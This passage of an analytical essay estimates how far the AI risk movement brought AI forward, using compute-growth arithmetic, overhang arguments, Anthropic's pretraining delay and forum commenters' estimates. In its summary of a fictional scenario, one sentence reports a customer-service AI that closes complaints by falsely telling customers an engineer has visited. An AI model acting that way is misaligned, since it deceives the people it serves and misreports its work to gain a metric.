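The commenter acknowledged that this could be wrong if much of the real progress had come from a chain of ideas, each depending on the one before, but thought it had come mostly from trying many things on better hardware.

### A late start in numbers

A small calculation shows what the 48-month estimate requires. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of g every year once developers start scaling, and that cheaper chips supply a factor of p whatever the developers do. If they start d years late with the original budget, their money buys pᵈ times as much computing as it would have bought at the original date. They can skip that part of the climb, which would have taken d × ln p / ln g years. The delay at the end is therefore:

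final delay = d × (1 − ln p / ln g)

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and 1.37 is roughly the middle of the estimates for yearly growth in computing per dollar from 2006 to 2021. A three-year late start then gives:

3 × (1 − 0.315 / 1.609) ≈ 2.4 years

Cheaper chips would make up only about seven months of the delay. They account for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and a late starter would still have to raise spending step by step, as the early starter did. The time made up does not depend on how far scaling continues, so a world that reached GPT-3's training compute 2.4 years late would also reach GPT-5's 2.4 years late.

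The late starter has to increase its spending faster to recover more of the delay. Suppose the early starter's scale-up took eight years, about as long as it took to get from AlexNet to GPT-3. At fivefold a year, compute grows about 390,000-fold. The late starter must grow its compute about 6.3-fold a year to finish a year and a half late instead of three years late, and about 11-fold a year to finish on the original date. Finishing on the original date means raising spending nearly eightfold every year for five years, compared with about 3.6-fold a year for the early starter.

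Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about threefold a year. Growth in compute and better methods together produce 15-fold progress a year. If researchers keep improving their methods at the usual rate during the three-year wait, better chips and methods together produce about 4.1-fold progress a year without any scaling, and the final delay falls to about 1.4 years. If methods stop improving until scaling begins, the final delay is about 2.7 years.

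The table gives the final delay, in years, in reaching a given level of ability if scaling had begun three years late. It is again based on a first climb of eight years.

| What improves during the wait | Compute then grows 4-fold a year | 5-fold | 7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Chips | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Chips, and methods at half the usual rate | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Chips, and methods at the usual rate | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

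A reasonable guess is that methods would have improved at half the usual rate during the delay. Google developed the transformer without very large models, but researchers with small budgets would have had less reason to look for methods that work best in large models.

The estimate of a 48-month delay is possible but optimistic. If scaling starts ten years late and compute grows at its original rate, the final delay is 4.8 years if methods improve at the usual rate during the wait, and 8.8 years if they don't improve at all. Assuming that scaling to AGI would have taken 15 years from the original start, finishing only four years late would require compute to grow about 6.3-fold a year if methods kept improving during the wait, and more than 20-fold a year if they didn't. The estimate therefore depends on researchers continuing to find better methods for ten years with no large models to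 test them on.

### Would the late climb have been faster?

*What just happened?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that anyone who succeeds in slowing scaling is "in for faster scaling later from a lower initial amount of spending". He preferred a world in which the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which they cost $1 billion. Many more companies can find $1 billion, and those that have just seen a run of that size work can quickly find ten times as much. A $10 billion run is close to the limit of what most of them could pay, so the next increase takes longer.

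The calculation partly supports this. A late starter that keeps to the old growth rate reaches the early starter's training compute 2.4 years late, but its final run costs less than half as much because chips have become cheaper. The late starter can therefore buy more compute with the same money.

Some companies have scaled up very quickly. OpenAI and Meta each grew about tenfold a year for six years, close to the 11-fold growth needed to erase a three-year delay. xAI trained Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, within two years of being founded. But Meta and xAI could see what other companies' larger models did, and Grok 3 came almost five years after GPT-3. No company would have had that advantage if they had all started late.

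The field as a whole has scaled more steadily. In 2020, a LessWrong writer argued that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang and would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later, the writer called the post "shrill". The money existed, but convincing the people who controlled it had proved much harder than the writer expected. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022, 27 months after publishing GPT-3, with nearly 70 times as much compute, which is growth of about 6.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's average for frontier language models since 2020 is about fivefold a year, even though that period includes the rush of money after ChatGPT.

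A late starter could probably have made up the most time in the early stages of scaling. A run like GPT-3's cost around $5 million, so Google or Microsoft could have gone straight from a small model to a very large one once somebody senior was convinced. Larger runs depend on how many chips factories can make. Even in the boom from early 2023 to the end of 2025, spending on AI chips grew only about 2.7-fold a year, and making up the whole delay would require eightfold yearly growth.

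Growth of fivefold to sevenfold a year therefore seems most likely if scaling had begun late. Starting three years late would then have left a final delay of perhaps one to two and a half years.

This reduction applies to a delay in when developers begin scaling. It can't be applied again to the one-to-three-year delay estimated for GPT-3 without OpenAI, because that estimate is for when a similar model would have appeared, and whoever built it in 2022 would already have used 2022's chips and methods. Later models would have been delayed by about as long unless compute had grown faster than it really did. For a two-year delay in 2022 to shrink to one year by the end of 2026, compute would have had to grow about sevenfold a year.

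### What the calculation leaves out

Training a large model takes chips and an organisation that can make thousands of them work together, notice when a run is going wrong and decide what to do about it. Engineers learned much of this by training large models, so if scaling had begun later, fewer people would have known how to do it. Engineers could still have learned some of it from speech recognition and translation, which Google was scaling up anyway. The lack of experience might have delayed a late starter by some months in building GPT-3. It would have been a bigger problem for a company trying to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in half the time it actually took, because there would have been nobody with the relevant experience to hire.

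More training text would have made up a little of the delay, because people would have kept writing web pages, scanning books and publishing computer code in the meantime.

Revenue could have had a larger effect, either lengthening the delay or shortening it. ChatGPT brought in customers and investors, whose money paid for later models. If a popular chatbot had appeared two years late, that money would have been two years late as well, and cheaper chips wouldn't have replaced it. But with better hardware, the first popular chatbot might have been considerably better than ChatGPT was in 2022, and it could have set off a bigger boom. However, companies like Google were already holding back chatbots they considered risky, and a more capable one might have made them more nervous as well as more ambitious.

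### The case against relying on overhangs

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo objects that overhang arguments served to excuse almost any speed-up. He writes that people chose the part of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit the pace in the long run. Christiano, for example, called neglected language-model agents "dry tinder", meaning that a later rush of investment would quickly produce all the easy improvements. He thought investing in the agents earlier would slow progress later. He made a similar argument for RLHF, which he said would stop people from underestimating AI and then being surprised by it.

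Either argument might be right on its own. But if people worried about AI risk increase funding, improve methods and raise public awareness, each time arguing that something else is the real limit, eventually nothing is left to limit progress. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Some people in the movement have also worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project.

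Ngo gives Sam Altman as an example of how convenient the argument could be. In 2022 or 2023, Altman told him that faster progress in methods would help relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware that supposedly made an overhang dangerous. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could also have changed his mind, but the two positions are hard to reconcile.

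Ngo's simpler view is that progress takes time, so earlier work lets people do more later, and the gains compound. He points out that Christiano himself expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, which would make early progress more valuable to anyone trying to build AGI.

Compounding can prevent a late starter from catching up, as in the first row of the table, but it does not make the delay longer than the late start. Suppose that all progress depends on earlier progress, including progress in chips. A world that starts three years late then repeats the same history three years later. At any given moment it may be far behind, and further behind as progress accelerates, but it still reaches each ability exactly three years after the first world did. The delay grows beyond three years only if the late world also progresses more slowly, perhaps because nobody has a leader to copy.

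Ngo objects that AI investment now redirects money on the scale of whole economies. It accounted for 39% of the growth of the American economy in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. This is a strong argument about how many chips factories make today, but a much weaker one about the years before 2020, when Nvidia was earning money from gamers and the early language models used a tiny share of its output. Even the first part of the boom hardly changed the price of computing. So it's reasonable to assume that chips would have improved at nearly the same rate without the early scalers, but it's much less certain that methods would have.

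Ngo adds that many people in the movement now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly on existing hardware. If that happens, work that people justified as a way to use up spare hardware will have brought the singularity closer. Ngo doesn't expect it to happen, but he argues that anyone who does can't consistently rely on a shortage of chips to make up for an early start.

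A late start would also have affected safety research. If chips and methods both improve at the usual rate during a three-year wait, and compute then grows fivefold a year, the eight-year climb takes about 6.4 years. Safety researchers get 1.4 more years before the climb ends, but about 1.6 fewer years to study large models. People who think most useful safety research needs such models could prefer the early start, while those who think the hard problems are theoretical, or that governments need time to act, would want the extra time.

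### A six-week delay at one company

A recent estimate for a single company seems to show that nearly all of a delay can be made up. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the wait could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

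The AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks would remain, whereas the range estimated above for the whole field has at least a third of a late start remaining.

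The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep testing methods on smaller models and use what they've learned when the big run starts. Chips not used for pretraining can do other work.

Lifland expects a much larger effect from delays that hold back the research itself. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. The group's median forecast is that doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays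 add up because the wait applies again to each new model.

The two-to-three-day figure therefore can't be used to estimate what would have happened without OpenAI in 2015 or 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and several competitors all have the staff, the chips and a plan. Without OpenAI in 2019, the research programme itself would have been missing, because hardly anyone else was pursuing it. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that in 2018 and 2019 the only people at DeepMind doing anything with language, as far as he remembers, were training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions. If 5% to 7% of a three-year late start remained, the final delay would be about two months. For GPT-3 to have been delayed by only two months, another company would have needed a similar model almost ready in May 2020. The largest comparable model outside OpenAI at that time was Microsoft's Turing-NLG,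 which was a tenth of GPT-3's size.

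## How many months or years do people think the movement added?

Most published guesses are that the AI risk movement made AI arrive six months to five years earlier, although some people have had ten years or more in mind. Nearly all these guesses come from online comments a sentence or two long, and few commenters explain how they reached their figures.

### What "quite large" meant

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka told members of an office in Berkeley, California, that the AI risk movement seemed to have had a "quite large" effect on when advanced AI would arrive. He and Ben Pace were about to close the office, which 500 to 600 people concerned with AI and related causes had used. The two later published their messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, and a commenter asked Habryka whether he meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade.

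One commenter answered that an average speed-up of a decade seemed extreme, and gave perhaps a 3% chance that people close to LessWrong had sped AI up by more than that. Another, who was "very angry about what happened", put the average at around five years. This surprised someone who had helped revive LessWrong and thought people had 10 to 40 years in mind. The reply was that the figure could only be that high if hardware had stopped improving, because otherwise computing would have become cheap enough for somebody to try today's methods within a decade.

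A 3% chance of more than ten years is compatible with quite different averages. If a missing development is equally likely to turn up in any year, the average delay m follows from:

e^(−10/m) = 0.03, so m ≈ 2.9 years

But someone who expected a delay of about five years, and probably between two and eight, would also put the chance of more than ten years at roughly 3%.

Some readers questioned whether the movement was responsible for the labs. One accepted that it was responsible for Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI, arguing that important people talking at effective altruist events doesn't show that OpenAI would have been impossible without effective altruism.

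### A history without the labs

David Manheim's imagined history of 2025 gives no single estimate, but its dates imply that the imagined world is roughly one to three years behind ours. In 2021 its cloud companies are quietly selling models somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a lag of one or two years. In 2025 it reaches the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about three years late. Models as big as GPT-4 follow in 2026. By 2028 it has mostly caught up with AI 2027, a real forecast in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027.

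The imagined world therefore goes from about three years behind to about one year behind between 2025 and 2028, covering five years of progress in three. If the original pace is fivefold growth in training compute a year, the late pace must be:

5^(5/3) ≈ 14.6-fold a year

In Manheim's imagined world, leading models cost only several million dollars in 2026, yet companies are putting billions into models by the beginning of 2027. That is a faster increase than OpenAI or Meta ever managed, and both started from a smaller base. Better hardware would make such a jump more attractive, but companies would still have to find the chips and learn to use them. If progress in the later years were no faster than it was in reality, the imagined world would stay about three years behind.

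Manheim cares at least as much about what happens to safety. In his story, companies leave customers to deal with harmful outputs, and later sell "variance control" instead of safety. One telephone company's program learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Managers respond to such failures by adding monitoring, but they keep using the programs because they save so much money. By the time people start to worry about losing control, it is probably too late. Manheim concludes that removing the movement wouldn't have given anyone more time to solve the problem, because hardly anyone would have known the problem existed.

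He says that the story isn't evidence, and parts of it are hard to believe. Google's long refusal to release its chatbot shows that companies can be cautious without fearing extinction. One reader also thought the story needed more than one change to history.

Another reader guessed that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would be only six months to a year behind by 2025. This reader thought machine intelligence was already a common ambition. Introductory philosophy courses covered thinking machines, many people knew the Turing test, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event in 1997. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. As neural networks improved, somebody would have tried to beat people at Go or build a much better chatbot. Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and funders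 may have helped particular companies, but many others were looking for similar opportunities.

Manheim replied that people who talk this way assume nothing could have been different. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would have focused on language models. The record only partly supports him. Microsoft built a 17-billion-parameter language model before GPT-3 came out, but a year after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

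### The estimates side by side

A critic of Anthropic made a smaller estimate in 2023, guessing that the company's existence alone had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months over about nine months, mainly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Paul Christiano's guess for his own research is even smaller, at a few days.

| Who | Date | What they remove from history | Estimated acceleration | Main reason |
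|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 2023 | The movement's ideas and community | "Quite large", with no number | It helped to found three leading labs |
| Reply to the question about Habryka's meaning | 2023 | Actions by people close to LessWrong | 3% chance of more than 10 years | Early AGI depends on details, but a decade is extreme |
| Angry commenter | 2023 | The same | About 5 years on average | None given |
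| Commenter who expected a fast catch-up | 2023 | An assumed ten-year head start | Less than 48 months | Chips would have kept improving |
| Critic of Anthropic | 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months | OpenAI hurried its releases |
| Christiano | 2023 | His own work on RLHF and language models | A few days | Safety researchers were a small part of the field |
| Manheim | 2025 | The movement, the fear, the labs and most AGI ambition | About 3 years in 2025 and 1 year in 2028, calculated from his dates | Late scaling on much better hardware |
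| Reader replying to Manheim | 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and direct replacements | 6 to 12 months | The ambition was already widespread |

The estimates in this column are for different questions, so their median would mean very little. For example, Christiano's estimate of a few days and the angry commenter's estimate of five years could both be right.

### Altman's compliment and Yudkowsky's regret

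In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had hastened AGI. A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* cited the tweet as a reason to ask whether the movement had done more harm than good. Someone more optimistic about AI replied that the tweet was reasonably neutral. Altman wants AGI, so he sees hastening it as an achievement, but to Yudkowsky it is close to the worst thing someone could be accused of.

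Altman gave no number of months or years. He can speak reliably about what influenced him in 2015, even if he was also teasing a critic. He knows much less about whether another company would have taken OpenAI's place, which matters for judging the pace of the whole field.

Yudkowsky's own view is less clear. One critic wrote that Yudkowsky had himself admitted that he mainly got people interested in AI, helped DeepMind and OpenAI into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. Someone who replied only vaguely remembered such statements, but recalled a tweet saying roughly that everyone had been getting along until Elon Musk blew it all up. If the tweet did say that, it was more a complaint about the founding of OpenAI than an admission of his own responsibility, but a half-remembered tweet is poor evidence either way.

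The same person thought that if Yudkowsky did believe this, he was wrong to regret it. They had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies like Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which they considered blind to the danger, and they saw DeepMind and OpenAI as a clear improvement. This claim is about who leads the field, so it could be true even if the movement brought AGI forward by several years.

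### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the disagreement is over what to remove from history. The reader who guessed six to twelve months kept Kurzweil, science fiction and the general ambition to build thinking machines, which is close to a narrow counterfactual. Manheim removed nearly all of that and estimated a delay of about three years by 2025. He removed more than the broad counterfactual does, since it keeps the ambition.

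The estimate also depends on which part of the movement someone imagines removing. The forum LessWrong, which people often describe as influential, was unusually quiet when OpenAI was getting started. Its members wrote 3,002 posts in 2011 and only 1,303 in 2016, according to a count in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Removing the forum in 2016 might have changed almost nothing, but a great deal could have changed without the introductions of 2010 and the conferences and books of 2014 and 2015.

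People also confuse when serious work began with when it produced a given result. If scaling had begun three years late, results would probably have come one to two and a half years late, so one person could say "three years" and another "one year" while agreeing about the history. The five-year estimate looks high if it refers to results. If results are delayed by about two-thirds as much as the start, a five-year delay requires scaling to begin about seven years late, around 2025 instead of 2018. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft would all have had to lose interest for years, though each had trained a model larger than GPT-2 by early 2020.

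The argument over Anthropic depended on the same distinction. Anthropic's critic thought that an early product release would bring transformative AI forward by at least as much, because money, talent and demand for chips would also arrive earlier and build on one another. The person who replied called this a big leap, arguing that companies already working on language models before ChatGPT had enough money to go at nearly full speed, and that GPT-4 would have been equally impressive whenever ChatGPT came out. The reply added that investors may respond more to how good AI is than to how long they have known about it. Each of these events would almost certainly have happened before transformative AI anyway, so on this view bringing them all forward by three months can't easily bring transformative AI forward by more than three months.

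The critic was right that ChatGPT wasn't an ordinary product release, since it changed what Google and many investors did. Even so, three months is closer to an upper limit than a lower one, unless releasing it early made later progress faster. An early release also alerted governments sooner, which lowers the estimate for anyone who expects regulation to slow AI.

The main disagreement is over whether vision or hardware was in short supply. In a message from October 2022, Habryka wrote that people who thought about AGI all day seemed much better at making progress towards it than the average AI researcher. He added that the movement might instead just attract clever people who are open to strange ideas, but thought this somewhat less likely. If he is right about the effect of thinking about AGI, removing a few dozen such people could delay progress by years. The commenters who gave lower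 figures assumed that somebody would try a large model once it became cheap, with or without a theory of where it would lead.

One commenter answered Habryka's side by listing people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Hassabis. The list is a good reason to think deep learning would have kept improving. It is less helpful for estimating when GPT-3 would have appeared, because most of these people worked for universities or companies that didn't try to train such a model first, and Sutskever, who did, was at OpenAI. The ordinary trend in language models would have reached GPT-3's scores a year or two later, which suggests that hardware and steady research would have made up for much of the missing vision if somebody had kept paying for larger models.

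### Credit and blame

In 2026 people in the movement argued about whether their attempts to bring more people and money into the field had done more harm than good. One participant wrote that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of this work, the total effect so far has probably been strongly negative. Habryka replied that one must then count the benefits just as broadly. He said the movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and is one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but found it plausible that they didn't.

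Another participant agreed and added that a world without the movement wouldn't have gained much time and would have faced the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". The person who had helped revive LessWrong wouldn't have traded the forum's whole history for five years of delay, and guessed that without the forum people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem.

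Habryka's rule is fair, but replaceability applies to the movement's benefits too. If so many people were interested in machine intelligence that someone else would soon have built the labs, some of them would probably have noticed the danger as well. Wiener, Good and Posner all did so without the movement's help. Anyone who argues that the movement hardly sped up AI because its ideas were already common should therefore give it less credit for the warnings. To claim both a small acceleration and a large benefit, they would have to explain why people who would build labs were easier to replace than people who would warn about the danger. Money could be the explanation, since companies can profit from more capable AI, whereas before about 2015 hardly anyone would pay for research on whether it might kill people.

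Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution that interest in funding AI safety can't be separated from AI progress, because without progress nobody takes safety seriously. If so, slower AI progress would have meant less safety research at every date. But the Singularity Institute was worrying about AI in the early 2000s, long before there was much progress. Interest therefore doesn't depend entirely on progress, though large budgets seem to depend on it much more.

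Habryka also distinguished two kinds of recruitment by the movement. He expects bad results from sending people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good results from putting people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. The Berkeley office had apparently done a good deal of the first kind. In the comments on its closure, one of the people who had run it wrote that leading people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic had been a huge part of its effect. Another commenter had the impression that the office conveyed a strong sense that speeding up AI was bad, but people could easily have heard that message there and still taken those jobs.

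### Has the effect worn off?

Another exchange was about whether new safety researchers still speed up AI. One participant argued that they used to, because the rest of the field didn't take AGI seriously. The safety community did only a small part of all the work on making AI more capable, but a much larger part of the work by people aiming at AGI, and so it helped create AGI labs. Now that many ordinary researchers and all the leading companies are aiming at AGI too, one more safety researcher should make much less difference.

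The reply was that talking about AGI has become respectable, but thinking independently about it is still rare. Most researchers who now use the term do so because their colleagues do, and they don't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously. People who take these ideas seriously can work out what to build next, and others then follow. The person replying cited Anthropic, arguing that its staff took the ideas more seriously than those of OpenAI or DeepMind, and that this helped the company catch up from very far behind.

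Anthropic's rise has other explanations, though. Its founders had already built GPT-3, and Google and Amazon supplied billions of dollars. The movement no longer supplies most of the people or money devoted to AGI, so the share of progress that depends on it has probably fallen a lot since 2020, even if a few independent thinkers may still speed up research. This affects how much recruiting someone today would speed up AI, but it doesn't change the estimates for the past.

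The person replying also objected that the calculation left out the creation of labs. Counting only safety researchers' papers and code would indeed miss most of what the movement may have done. But counting everything the labs later produced would be equally misleading, because other companies would have produced much of it anyway.

### Who is guessing

Most of the people who give these estimates are insiders, who can easily overrate their own importance. Someone who has spent years in a small movement, and believes that AI will decide humanity's future, may naturally think the movement changed when advanced AI will arrive. Guilt, like pride, can lead people to overrate their influence. Habryka wrote his January 2023 message a few months after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company, which had greatly reduced his trust in the people around him. In his earlier message,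 he suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his community become more professional, and that people who feel this way often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past.

Staff at the labs have the opposite temptation. If someone else would have built the same thing a few months later, they can enjoy the success without feeling responsible for the danger. Shane Legg's "Maybe we've sped things up a bit" and Christiano's estimate of a few days are both convenient in this way, though neither is unreasonable. Competitors' staff might be more objective about a particular lab, but they also work for companies that benefited from the boom.

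The commenters are also not independent of one another. The 2023 question gave two options, 6 to 48 months or more than a decade, which may have influenced the answers. Agreement among people who read the same forum is weak evidence of what researchers at Google, Baidu or Microsoft would estimate.

Nobody seems to have run a structured survey. To get useful answers, a researcher would survey people inside and outside the movement separately, and tell them exactly which organisations and beliefs to imagine removed from history. The researcher would ask for a range of dates by which a particular result, such as a model as capable as GPT-3, would have arrived, because a question about "AI timelines" in general would produce the same mixture of answers again.
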